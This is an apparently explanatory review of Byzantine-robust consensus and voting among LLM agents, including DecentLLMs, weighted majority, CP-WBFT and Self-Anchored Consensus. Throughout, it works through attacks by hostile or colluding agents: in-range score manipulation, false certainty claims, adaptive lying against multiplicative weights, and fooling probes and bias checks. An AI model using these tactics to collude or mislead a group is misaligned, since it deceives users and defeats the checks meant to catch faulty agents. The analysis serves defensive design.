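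### DecentLLMs step by step

DecentLLMs uses the geometric median. A question passes through the system as follows:

1. The user sends the question to all workers. They answer in parallel, without seeing each other's answers.
2. Each worker broadcasts its answer to the evaluators in a way that ensures they all receive the same text.
3. Each evaluator gives every answer 0 to 20 points on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts and whether its logic is consistent.
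4. The evaluators exchange their scores. Each one computes the geometric median of the scores for every answer and selects the answer with the highest result.
5. Each evaluator sends the winning answer to the user, who can rely on what the majority returns. The scores and signatures go onto a blockchain.

The protocol assumes that messages arrive within a known time, and that honest agents form a majority among both the workers and the evaluators.

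On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs gave 71 correct answers. Jo and Park estimated that a leader-based system would give 64 with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. They did not run these systems but assumed that the leader would always propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of DecentLLMs. The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3, were also much stronger than the workers, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The test did not measure how well an evaluator would have answered the questions alone.

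Consensus took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile. In simulations of the leader-based systems, with hostile agents always leading first, the delay grew almost in proportion to their number.

In one example run, nine evaluators scored ten answers. A hostile worker submitted a deliberately poor answer, and a hostile evaluator gave it 100 points and all the others 0. The geometric median gave the hostile answer only 28.5 points. The winning answer was correct and scored 88.2. However, a wrong answer from an honest worker came fourth with 83.0 points, ahead of two correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6.

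Jo and Park then added more hostile evaluators to the eight honest ones. A correct answer won with up to six hostile evaluators, but the hostile answer won with seven. They say that seven exceeded the geometric median's limit, but seven out of fifteen is a minority, and by a formula they give elsewhere, f ≤ (n − 1)/2, the rule should withstand it. A breakdown point guarantees only that the attacker cannot push a score arbitrarily far, and on a scale with a maximum of 100 points, a smaller shift may be enough to make the wrong answer win.

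The ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood this attack. Seven zeros would have lowered the two best answers, both correct, to 66 points, the lowest honest score for each. Seven scores of 100 would have raised the hostile answer to only 39, its highest honest score. A likely reason for the difference is that seven identical false vectors all pull in the same direction, while honest evaluators' scores on the five criteria differ and partly cancel out.

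### False scores within the honest range

The hostile evaluators in these tests gave extreme scores to an obviously bad answer, but an attacker that knows the rule can give scores that look honest. Suppose five honest evaluators score the answer 476 at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9, and the answer 456 at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The medians are 8 and 7, so 476 wins. If two colluding evaluators then each score 476 at 6 and 456 at 9, the medians become 7 and 8, and 456 wins. 456 also wins under the plain mean and under a trimmed mean that drops two scores at each end.

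No outlier test can identify the two colluding evaluators, because some honest evaluators gave the same scores they did. The attack works because the honest scores vary by more than the gap between the two answers' scores. If every honest evaluator had given the answer 476 at least 8 points and the answer 456 at most 5, the colluders could not have changed which answer had the higher median.

With the DecentLLMs scores, a single hostile evaluator could make a wrong answer win under the median. Suppose the hostile evaluator had given 100 points to the wrong answer in fourth place, as two honest evaluators did, and had given every other answer the lowest score it received from an honest evaluator. The wrong answer would then have a median of 85 points, and the best correct answers would have 84. The mean would still have put a correct answer first, by 86.2 to 82.6. These figures use total scores,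 whereas the geometric median depends on the scores for each criterion and might have resisted the attack.

Jo and Park acknowledge that the geometric median is vulnerable when honest evaluators' scores vary widely. They suggest that evaluators could debate to reduce the variation, but a debate would also give hostile evaluators a chance to influence the honest ones.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask which aggregation rule is best against the worst possible attacker. In their model, n experts each receive a signal that points to one of two states of the world. Honest experts report their signals. Up to k hostile experts know the true state, see all the honest reports and coordinate their own. Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal observer who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest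 signals are related.

If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k lowest and the k highest reports. In the ticket vote, with k = 1, this removes one vote for each total and leaves three votes for 476 and two for the other total, so the forecast for 476 is 60%. If the loss is the squared difference, a different rule is best, but it is also simple to compute.

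The regret depends on the share γ of experts that are hostile, not on the number of experts, so adding experts does not help if the same fraction is hostile. For absolute loss, the part of the regret due to hostile experts is at most proportional to γ/(1 − 2γ). Raising γ from 10% to 20% multiplies this bound by about 2.7.

These results require all honest experts to be equally accurate, which is not true of the ticket group, where E and F run on weaker models. The designer must also know k, and the hostile share must stay below a limit that depends on how informative the signals are. When Guo and Kong allowed more varied reports and more general relations between signals, they found that a small group of hostile experts could attack the result effectively.

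### Randomized smoothing

Robust averages tolerate a limited number of false inputs, however false each one is. Randomized smoothing, a technique first used to certify neural-network classifiers, instead requires a limit on how far the inputs move. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents that try to agree on a number between 0 and 1.

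Each agent reads its neighbors' numbers and chooses a new one. To smooth this decision, the software adds small random amounts to the input numbers, asks the model again, and repeats this many times. It then takes a trimmed mean of the model's outputs. The theorem behind the method divides the possible outputs into regions. Let p_A be a lower bound on how often the output falls in the most common region, and p_B an upper bound for the second most common. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common region stays the same as long as the total change δ in the inputs satisfies

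‖δ‖ < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.128. If one neighbor shifts its number by 0.1, the guarantee holds. If two neighbors do so, the total change is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on ten GPT-3.5 agents in a ring. With hostile agents present, honest agents ended an average of 0.1251 away from where they would have been without an attack. Smoothing reduced this to 0.0129. The hostile agents could shift their numbers only by a limited amount, and the theorem does not cover larger shifts. It also applies to the most common region, not to the trimmed mean that the software returns.

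The software also queries each neighbor several times to check whether its reports are consistent. This can expose a model that gives erratic answers, but an attacker that controls its own agent can repeat the same false number each time.

The method is also hard to apply to written answers, because the theorem needs inputs that Gaussian noise can be added to. Adding "not" to the sentence about the ticket discount barely changes the text but reverses the rule.

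### When honest evaluators share a bias

Robust averages depend on honest scores clustering near the truth. If they cluster around a wrong value, the median will reproduce that value even without a hostile minority. Suppose all the evaluators give long explanations higher scores. G can then get high scores from the honest evaluators by writing a long, well-formatted argument for 456.

Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that scores alone may not reveal such a bias. In their model, each score depends on the answer's quality and on an irrelevant feature, such as length. When both influence the judges to a similar degree, the scores have the same statistical pattern whichever of the two is quality. Without further information, neither more answers nor a cleverer analysis of agreement can separate them.

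Their remedy is to change the irrelevant feature on purpose. A program rewrites some answers, for instance by shortening them without changing their claims, and the same judges score both versions. Differences between the two scores show what the judges respond to besides quality. The method then reduces the effect of these reactions on the scores and gives less weight to combinations of judges that react strongly.

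Shin and Sala tested this on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small judge models. On human preferences between chatbot answers, it was 64.6% accurate, compared with 51.7% for a majority vote and 55.1% for the plain mean. But a method without rewriting was slightly more accurate at detecting toxic comments.

The remedy works only for biases the designers think to test for, and the rewriting must not change the quality of the answer. The judges in these experiments were biased but not hostile. A hostile judge that recognized the two versions of an answer could give both the same score, which would make it look unbiased and could increase its weight.

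## How much weight a vote should carry

Luo and colleagues let the leader of each round set the voting weights, and other designers use their own formulas. Around 1980, economists derived the best possible weights for cases where all voters are honest and the designer knows how accurate each one is. But the same weights can let a small hostile minority decide the outcome.

### The log-odds rule

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered people who share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right course of action, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same rule. If voter i chooses the right one of two answers with probability p(i), the group is right most often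 when it takes a weighted majority vote with the weights

w(i) = ln(p(i) / (1 − p(i))).

A vote's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. An agent with an accuracy of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. An agent with an accuracy of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. A voter that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer.

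The rule follows from comparing how likely the votes would be if each answer were right. Suppose the only possible answers to the ticket question are 476 and 456. A, with an accuracy of 0.9, answers 476, and four agents, each with an accuracy of 0.6, answer 456. If 476 is right, the chance of exactly these votes is 0.9 × 0.4⁴, or 0.0230. If 456 is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6⁴, or 0.0130. If both totals were equally likely before the vote, the probability that 476 is right is now 0.64.

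Each vote for 476 multiplies the ratio of the two chances by p/(1 − p), and each vote for 456 divides it by the same amount. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum of weights, and it is positive exactly when 476 is the more likely answer. No rule that uses only the votes can do better than always choosing the more likely answer.

In the example, A's weight of 2.20 exceeds its four opponents' combined weight of 1.62, and it would take six agents like them to outvote A. A simple majority vote among the five agents would be right 79% of the time, less often than A alone.

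Weaker agents can still improve a group's accuracy if their votes carry less weight. Shapley and Grofman give an example with two voters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. One of the best voters alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted majority 92.7%. Under the weighted rule, the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't.

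A voter's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a designer can compute it once and use it in any group. The voter's influence, however, depends on the others. An agent at 0.70 decides alone beside agents at 0.60 and 0.55, because its weight of 0.85 exceeds their combined 0.61. If the weakest agent improves to 0.65, any two of the three can outvote the third, and the best rule is a simple majority. (The weights that Shapley and Grofman print are smaller by a constant factor because they are base-10 logarithms, which doesn't change any decision.)

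The rule assumes that the voters' errors are independent, which is often false for agents that run on the same model. It also assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If one is more likely, the other should need more than half the weight to win.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the log-odds rule to combine language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) extend the rule to questions with K possible answers. They shuffle the answer options, which makes every position equally likely to hold the right answer. The best weight is then ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, A has a weight of 3.30 and an agent with p = 0.6 has 1.50, so three such agents can outvote A if they choose the same option. Independent agents seldom make the same mistake when there are several wrong options, so their agreement is stronger evidence.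 Colluding agents can easily exploit this by agreeing on one wrong option.

### Three strong agents against seven weaker ones

Suppose a group has ten agents. Three have been right on 90% of past questions and seven on 70%. On a question with two possible answers, the three get a log-odds weight of 2.20 each and the seven get 0.85 each. The three hold 6.59 of the total 12.52, or 53%. They are 30% of the agents, but if they turn hostile and agree on a wrong answer, they win even when the other seven all answer correctly.

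Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, give a similar example in which ten agents look for the center of a circle. Three malicious agents with high reputations answer (3, 1), and seven honest ones correctly answer (3, −1). A vote weighted by past reputation returns the wrong center if the three together have more weight than the seven.

A designer could instead make each weight equal to the agent's accuracy. The three would then have a total weight of 2.7 against 4.9 for the seven honest agents. They would lose if all seven were correct, but agents with an accuracy of 0.7 are seldom all correct at once. The table shows how often the group of ten would answer correctly under four rules, if honest agents err independently and a coin flip decides ties.

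| Weight of each vote | Share held by the three | Right if all ten are honest | Right if the three attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal votes) | 30% | 96.2% | 49% |
| p | 36% | 98.0% | 33% |
| p − 1/2 | 46% | 98.2% | 8% |
| ln(p/(1 − p)) | 53% | 98.2% | 0% |

The log-odds rule is the most accurate in an honest group, but it beats weights equal to accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Under the log-odds rule, the group answers incorrectly whenever the three attack. Equal votes are less accurate in an honest group but withstand attacks best. A designer who thinks an attack is even slightly likely therefore has reason to choose more equal weights than the log-odds rule gives.

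The rule in the third row, p − 1/2, comes from Berend and Kontorovich (2013), *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, who use it when the designer has to estimate accuracy from very few test questions. The log-odds rule is risky with so few questions, because an agent that answers all ten questions of a test correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and so an infinite weight. A hostile agent that did well on an easy test could then overrule everyone else. Under p − 1/2, no agent's weight can exceed 0.5. Berend and Kontorovich consider this a drawback because the rule cannot take full advantage of a single highly competent expert, but the limit offers some protection when that expert may be hostile.

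### The fault bound in weight

The example shows why a weighted group needs a fault bound in weight instead of a number of agents. Berend and Kontorovich note that a weighted majority vote fails exactly when the voters that are right hold no more than half of the total weight. The group is therefore safe on a question with two answers if

hostile weight + weight of honest agents that are wrong < half of the total weight.

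When each agent's weight equals its accuracy, the three hostile agents hold 2.7 of the total weight of 7.6, and half is 3.8. One mistaken honest agent, with a weight of 0.7, raises the wrong side to 3.4, but a second raises it to 4.1, which is a majority. The group therefore answers correctly only a third of the time under attack, although the hostile agents hold well under half the weight.

With two-thirds quorums, hostile agents must hold less than a third of the total weight, instead of less than half. If all votes count equally, ten agents can withstand three Byzantine members. Under log-odds weights, a third of the total is 4.17. One strong agent holds 2.20 and two hold 4.39, so the group can withstand only one hostile strong agent. It can withstand four of the weaker agents, which together hold 3.39. Guaranteeing safety against any f agents requires the f heaviest to hold less than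 a third of the total weight, so f = 1 here.

The bound also changes whenever the weights change. A group that was safe when its agents had equal weights may become unsafe after some of them build up a good record, even if no agent joins or leaves.

### Learning weights from mistakes

The log-odds rule requires the designer to know each agent's accuracy in advance. The weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) present in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, needs no such knowledge. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

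1. Every agent starts with a weight of 1.
2. The agents answer a question, and the group gives the answer with the larger total weight.
3. The group learns the right answer and halves the weight of every agent that was wrong.
4. The process repeats with the next question.

If the best of n agents makes m mistakes over the whole series of questions, the group makes at most

2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

mistakes. Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, gives a short proof. Whenever the group is wrong, the agents that were wrong held at least half of the total weight. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at n, so after M group mistakes it is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. It can never fall below the weight of the best agent, which is (1/2)ᵐ. Therefore (1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ, and solving for M gives the bound.

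For example, suppose there are eight agents and the best one makes five mistakes. The bound is 2.41 × (5 + 3), or 19.3, so the group makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Doubling the number of agents raises the bound by only 2.41. If four of the eight agents make no more than five mistakes each, a stronger version of the theorem lowers the bound to 14.

Littlestone and Warmuth make no assumption about how the questions arise or why agents err. The bound therefore holds even if the other agents know the algorithm, see all the weights and coordinate their answers. It also holds if most agents are hostile, because the group learns the right answer after every question. Suppose one of eight agents is always right and the other seven always lie. The liars' combined weight falls from 7 to 3.5, then 1.75, then 0.875, so the group makes three mistakes and then follows the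 honest agent.

An adaptive adversary can do better by having only as many agents lie as it needs. On the first question, five lie and two tell the truth, so the wrong answer wins 5 to 3 and those two keep their full weight. Continuing this way, the adversary can cause five mistakes but not a sixth. After five, the total weight is at most 8 × (3/4)⁵, or about 1.9, and the honest agent holds 1 of that, which is more than half.

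The algorithm also works with more than two possible answers. When the group picks a wrong answer, that answer has at least as much weight as the right one, so at least half the total weight is on wrong answers. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for a version that changes weights only after a group mistake.

### Gentler penalties and random choice

An agent's penalty for a mistake can also be smaller than half its weight. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a bound of 2(1 + ε)m + (2 ln n)/ε on the group's mistakes when each mistake removes a fraction ε of an agent's weight. With eight agents and a 10% penalty, this is about 2.2m + 42. The smaller penalty reduces how much the best agent's mistakes add to the bound, but the group takes longer to find out which agent is best. By these formulas, the 10% penalty is better than halving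 only if the best agent makes more than about 160 mistakes.

The group can also choose one agent at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and give that agent's answer. Blum shows that with halving, the expected number of mistakes is then below 1.39m + 2 ln n, or about 11 in the example with eight agents and m = 5. If the adversary cannot predict the random choice, it can no longer guarantee a mistake by giving a wrong answer slightly more than half the weight.

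An adaptive agent may still gain something when mistakes are limited. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) describes a group of one honest agent and one malicious agent that tries to cause as much loss as possible. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies the same model. The honest agent is right with probability μ, while the malicious one always knows the right answer. Each agent answers 0 or 1. The group's prediction is the weighted average of their answers, and its loss is the distance between this average and the truth.

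If the malicious agent has to plan all its lies in advance, the long-run loss per question is at most 1 − μ, the loss from following the honest agent alone. A malicious agent that adapts to its current weight can do more damage. For example, it might lie when it holds half the weight. If the honest agent is right, the malicious agent's weight is halved, which reduces its share to one third. It then tells the truth until the honest agent makes a mistake, which raises its share back to one half, and lies again. With μ = 0.9, this strategy raises the long-run loss from 10% to 11.5%. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise it above 1 − μ², which is 19% here.

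They also show that shrinking the penalties over time removes this advantage. In their version, a mistake reduces an agent's weight by 21% on the hundredth question and by 2.3% on the ten-thousandth. The long-run loss then returns to 10%, even against an adaptive agent. However, smaller penalties make the group slower to react if an agent turns hostile after many honest answers.

### When the mistake bound is useful

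The bound depends on someone revealing the right answer after every question. A calculator can do this for the ticket problem, and a weather forecaster can check a prediction the next day. Ai and colleagues point out that in some uses of language models, such as automatic data labeling, nobody ever reveals the right answer, so they estimate each agent's accuracy from how its answers correlate with those of the others. This outperformed majority voting in their tests, but the method assumes that agents do no worse than random guessing, which is false when agents collude to lie.

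Treating the group's own answer as the right one is especially dangerous. In the group of ten agents with log-odds weights, the three strong agents could win one vote with a wrong answer, and the seven honest agents would then lose half their weight even though they were right. The share of the three would rise from 53% to 69%, and every further attack would increase it.

The bound is also useful only if at least one agent remains good throughout. If the best of eight agents is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions, the bound allows 730 mistakes, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The agent with the most weight also need not be the best one at the end. Suppose the group of ten uses halving for 50 questions, and each agent makes mistakes at its usual rate. The three strong agents make five mistakes each and the other seven make 15 each, so each strong agent has 1,024 times the weight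 of a weaker one, and the three together have 99.8% of the total. If they then turn hostile, the group gives at least nine wrong answers in a row before the other seven can outvote them.

Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a version for when the best agent changes over time. It stops reducing an agent's weight once it falls to a small share of the total, so an agent that starts poorly can recover quickly. With eight agents, weights halved after each mistake, and a threshold of 1/80 of the total weight, each change of the best agent adds about 23 mistakes to the bound, and each mistake by the current best agent adds 3.1 instead of 2.4. The threshold also helps hostile agents, because a liar that the group has already caught keeps some weight and can regain influence by answering correctly for a while.

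The bound counts all mistakes equally, so an adversary can save its permitted mistakes for the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

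## Confidence stated by the sender and confidence assigned by the receiver

A weight based on past accuracy reflects how good an agent usually is. A confidence score can also reflect how sure the agent is about the question at hand. If E suspects that it has misread the ticket discount, it can report low confidence, and the group can count its vote for less. In principle, the log-odds rule can use stated confidence in place of measured accuracy. But an agent that claims to be 100% sure then gets an infinite weight and faces no penalty for the claim.

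### Four signals with the same name

Developers use the word "confidence" for at least four measurements. They differ in who produces the number, and therefore in who can falsify it.

| Signal | Source | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent writes a number next to its answer | The agent |
| Token probability | Software reads how likely the model found each token (piece of text) that it produced | Whoever runs the model or writes its instructions |
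| Probe | A small classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering | Whoever runs the model |
| Receiver-side score | The receiving agent judges the content of the message | The receiver |

Token probabilities can mislead even when nobody tampers with them, although they look more objective than a stated confidence number. If G is instructed to answer 456, its model may produce "456" with a probability close to 1. That figure measures how likely the next token is under those instructions, so it is little evidence of the price of the tickets. Many commercial providers also don't reveal token probabilities, so a group of agents from several companies may have to do without them.

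A sender can't set the score a receiver gives its message. It can only try to word the message so that the receiver's model rates it highly. A hostile receiver can invent scores, but if every agent keeps its scores to itself, this spoils only the hostile agent's own answer. In DecentLLMs, by contrast, the evaluators' scores help choose the answer for everyone.

### How accurate stated confidence is

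Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 previously unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875.

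Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is wrong on 37% of them.

Other evidence is less favorable. *Position* (2026), a paper on the self-consistency of language models, notes that the models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests of seven frontier models in which stated confidence was uninformative, and notes that a measure based on token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better.

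Confidence scores can be useful for ranking even if they are too high or too low overall. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

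That result concerns one model ranking its own attempts. A group has to compare confidence between models, so the level of stated confidence matters as well as the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench, while Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for most of its answers. In a group containing both, a rule that favors the more confident agent could often favor the less reliable one.

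The Brier score rewards honesty, because an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. This works only if the agent's goal is to score well. G's goal is to make the group answer 456, so it has no reason to state a confidence below 1.0.

### Following the most confident agent

The best-known protocol based on these signals is CP-WBFT, short for "confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerant" consensus, by Zheng and colleagues. It comes in two versions. In the prompt version, each agent writes its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, following a guide in which 0.8 to 1.0 means that it has verified the solution. In the hidden-state version, a probe supplies the number. Either way, the protocol then works as follows:

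1. Each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbors, the agents it exchanges messages with. If a neighbor is more confident, the agent adopts that neighbor's answer.
2. The protocol groups the agents by their new answers and computes each group's average confidence. The answer with the highest average wins. The number of supporters matters only if two averages are equal.

Suppose the seven agents with the concert tickets all exchange messages. A, B, C and D answer 476 with a confidence of 0.9, and E and F answer 456 with 0.7. Without G, the protocol works well, since E and F adopt 476 and the group is unanimous. But if G answers 456 and states a confidence of 1.0, the other six are all less confident, so the whole group ends up with 456. A plain majority vote on the original answers would have returned 476 by four votes to three.

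The second step would offer little protection by itself. If the agents skipped the first step, 476 would win with an average of 0.9 against 0.8, but only because E and F lower the average for 456. G could instead answer 457, which would win with an average of 1.0 because G would be its only supporter. Under this rule, a single vote can beat any number of slightly less confident ones.

### The CP-WBFT experiments

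Zheng and colleagues did not test this kind of liar. Six of their seven agents were "Byzantine" only in the sense that they were weaker models. Each task had ten hand-picked questions.

With the probe, the group's answer was right on every question, in all seven network arrangements and on all three tasks (school math, commonsense questions, and a safety task that mixed harmless requests that sound dangerous with some harmful ones). On the math and safety tasks, the group's answer was still right on every question when 14 agents were weak and only one was strong.

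At the start, exactly one of the seven agents was right. By the end, all seven were right in a fully connected network, three in a chain, and two in a star with a weak agent at its center. This is what we would expect if the strong agent's answer reached only its direct neighbors, so the probe must have rated the strong agent above its neighbors every time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the strong model was right and the weak one wrong on every chosen question, so a score that only identified the stronger model would have done equally well. On a broader set of math questions, the answers that the probe classified as right were wrong 18% of the time for the strong model and 23% of the time for the weak one. On commonsense questions, the best probes were right only 75% to 78% of the time.

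Stated confidence gave mixed results. On math, the agents' average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% in the fully connected network, but only from 67% to 69% in a star with a weak center. On the safety questions, it fell from 20% to 9% in a tree and from 17% to 4% in the same kind of star. The prompt's wording may partly explain these drops, since agents rated their confidence that they *should* answer, not that their answer was appropriate. Each task also had only ten questions, so a few changed answers make a large difference.

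### Why the probe needs access to every agent

The probe in CP-WBFT takes the activations of one layer, averages them over the tokens in the answer, compresses the result from about 4,096 numbers to 256, and estimates whether the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues trained it on answers marked as right or wrong. They chose the layer separately for each model and task, for instance layer 12 for one model and layer 16 for another on math.

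Because the protocol compares neighbors, it needs this number even from hostile agents. If G runs on its owner's computer, it has to send either the number or its activations. If G computes and sends the number, the probe becomes stated confidence again. If G sends its activations, its owner could substitute activations recorded from a correct answer to another question.

The probe's score is hard to fake only if one trusted operator runs all the models. Even then, the operator needs answers marked right or wrong from each model in the group, and can't score an agent whose model it has never seen. Zheng and colleagues trained their probe on honest mistakes, and it is not known whether it would recognize a model that lies on instruction.

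### Letting the receiver do the scoring

Lee and colleagues designed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) to avoid relying on anything that a sender reports about itself. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. It then repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbors.
2. It scores each answer it has received. The prompt asks its model to solve the problem independently, compare the results and give a number between 0 and 1.
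3. It looks at the answers that it scored strictly below its own, and drops up to f of them, starting with the lowest.
4. Its model reads the remaining answers, with their scores, and writes a new one. The prompt advises it to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is right.

Suppose f is 3 in the ticket group. A assigns a confidence of 0.95 to the answer 476, regardless of who sent it, and 0.1 to the answer 456. It drops the answers from E, F and G and keeps 476. The confidence G states has no effect, because A never reads it.

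If E still applies the discount to all twelve tickets, however, it might score 456 at 0.9 and 476 at 0.3. It then drops three of the four correct answers and keeps the answers from F and G. Lee and colleagues describe this as a key failure mode of their method, because an overconfident agent can discard the messages that would have corrected it. A higher f makes this worse. With f = 1, E would have kept three correct answers instead of one.

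SAC also requires more model calls than a plain majority vote. Seven agents running six rounds make 91 calls per question, compared with seven for the vote.

### Networks with missing links

SAC doesn't require every agent to hear from every other. This saves messages, but filtering can then effectively disconnect parts of the network. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. One group starts with the number 0 and the other with 1. Each agent discards the highest and the lowest number it receives and averages the rest with its own. Every agent therefore discards the number from the other group, and the groups never agree even though no agent is hostile. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) uses an example of this kind to show that many links alone do not guarantee consensus when agents filter.

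The relevant property is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, disjoint groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbors outside that group. Two such groups can therefore never both be closed to the outside. The network of eight agents is only 1-robust, because each agent has just one neighbor outside its group. Seven fully connected agents are 4-robust, because the smaller of any two disjoint groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbors outside the group.

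No network of seven agents can be more robust than that, but reaching this level doesn't take all 21 possible links. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) studies how to get the highest robustness from the fewest links, and its method needs 18 for seven agents. Lee and colleagues used such networks in their tests.

W-MSR is the standard method for agreement on numbers. Each agent discards up to f of the highest values and up to f of the lowest, then takes a weighted average of the rest. According to *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024), the honest agents reach consensus within the range of their initial values if the network is (2f + 1)-robust. Here, f is the maximum number of Byzantine neighbors any honest agent can have, so a large network can contain more than f Byzantine agents in total. A network of seven agents can be at most 4-robust,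 which is enough for f = 1.

Anand and Pappas tested a filter of this type with language models on a partly connected network. They checked by computer that the network met the theoretical condition for up to four hostile agents. In that range the models usually agreed even without the filter, so it added little. In a fully connected network, the filter helped greatly even when set for the wrong number of attackers. With f set to 6, all ten runs reached agreement at each of zero, two and four attackers, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively, without the filter. Overestimating f did no harm in this test because the agents had no preference among the numbers, but it can do harm on a question with one right answer, as E's example shows.

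### What the SAC guarantee covers

Lee and colleagues require only (f + 1)-robustness, so seven agents are enough for f = 3. This requirement is lower than W-MSR's because SAC drops fewer messages. Each message an agent ignores can lower the network's robustness by one. W-MSR can drop 2f messages, while SAC drops only the f with the lowest scores. After filtering, a network that was (f + 1)-robust is still at least 1-robust, so at least one agent can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

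The paper's conclusion that the reliable agents stay connected to one another does not follow, because the agent that reaches everyone may be hostile, and so may the intermediaries. Suppose A scores its own answer and those of E, F and G at 0.9, and those of B, C and D at 0.8. It drops B, C and D. If those three likewise drop the other reliable agents, no reliable agent hears from another, although the network met the condition. (2f + 1)-robustness would prevent this, since each agent would have enough links to lose f honest neighbors to the filter and still hear from an honest one. W-MSR requires the same condition, which limits seven agents to f = 1.

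The second guarantee is that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent. This is easy to prove for a reliable receiver. Suppose A keeps an answer that it scored below those of all the reliable agents, including its own. That answer must come from a Byzantine agent. A must already have dropped f answers with scores as low or lower, so these also came from Byzantine agents. A would then have at least f + 1 Byzantine neighbors, which the assumption rules out.

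The paper states the property for every agent, but the proof does not cover a receiver that is itself faulty. The limit on Byzantine neighbors applies only to agents outside the Byzantine set, so a weak agent may have more than f of them. The property can fail even when a weak agent has f or fewer. Suppose E is unsure and gives the answer 456 a score of 0.4 and the answer 476 a score of 0.8. No answer scores below E's own 0.4, so E drops nothing and keeps G's answer, although every reliable agent scored 0.8.

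That failure is fairly harmless, because E can see that 476 has the higher score and will probably switch. The earlier case, in which E is sure of 456 and scores 476 at 0.3, is dangerous. The guarantee holds there, because the lowest score of a reliable agent is 0.3 and everything E keeps scores at least that high, but E still discards three correct answers.

The guarantee does not ensure correct answers for reliable receivers either, because it compares scores that are only as good as the model that assigns them. The experiments count an agent as reliable if it runs on the stronger model, which got about a fifth of the problems wrong in one test. On those problems, the lowest reliable score may belong to a wrong answer.

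### Attackers that claim certainty

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the prompt version of CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents over six rounds. Most tests used the same mix of agents as the ticket group, with one attacker. In the test on HMMT-25, a set of competition math problems, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents faced three attackers. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy in fully connected networks before and after the exchange.

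| Test | Strong model | Under CP-WBFT | Under SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 harder problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
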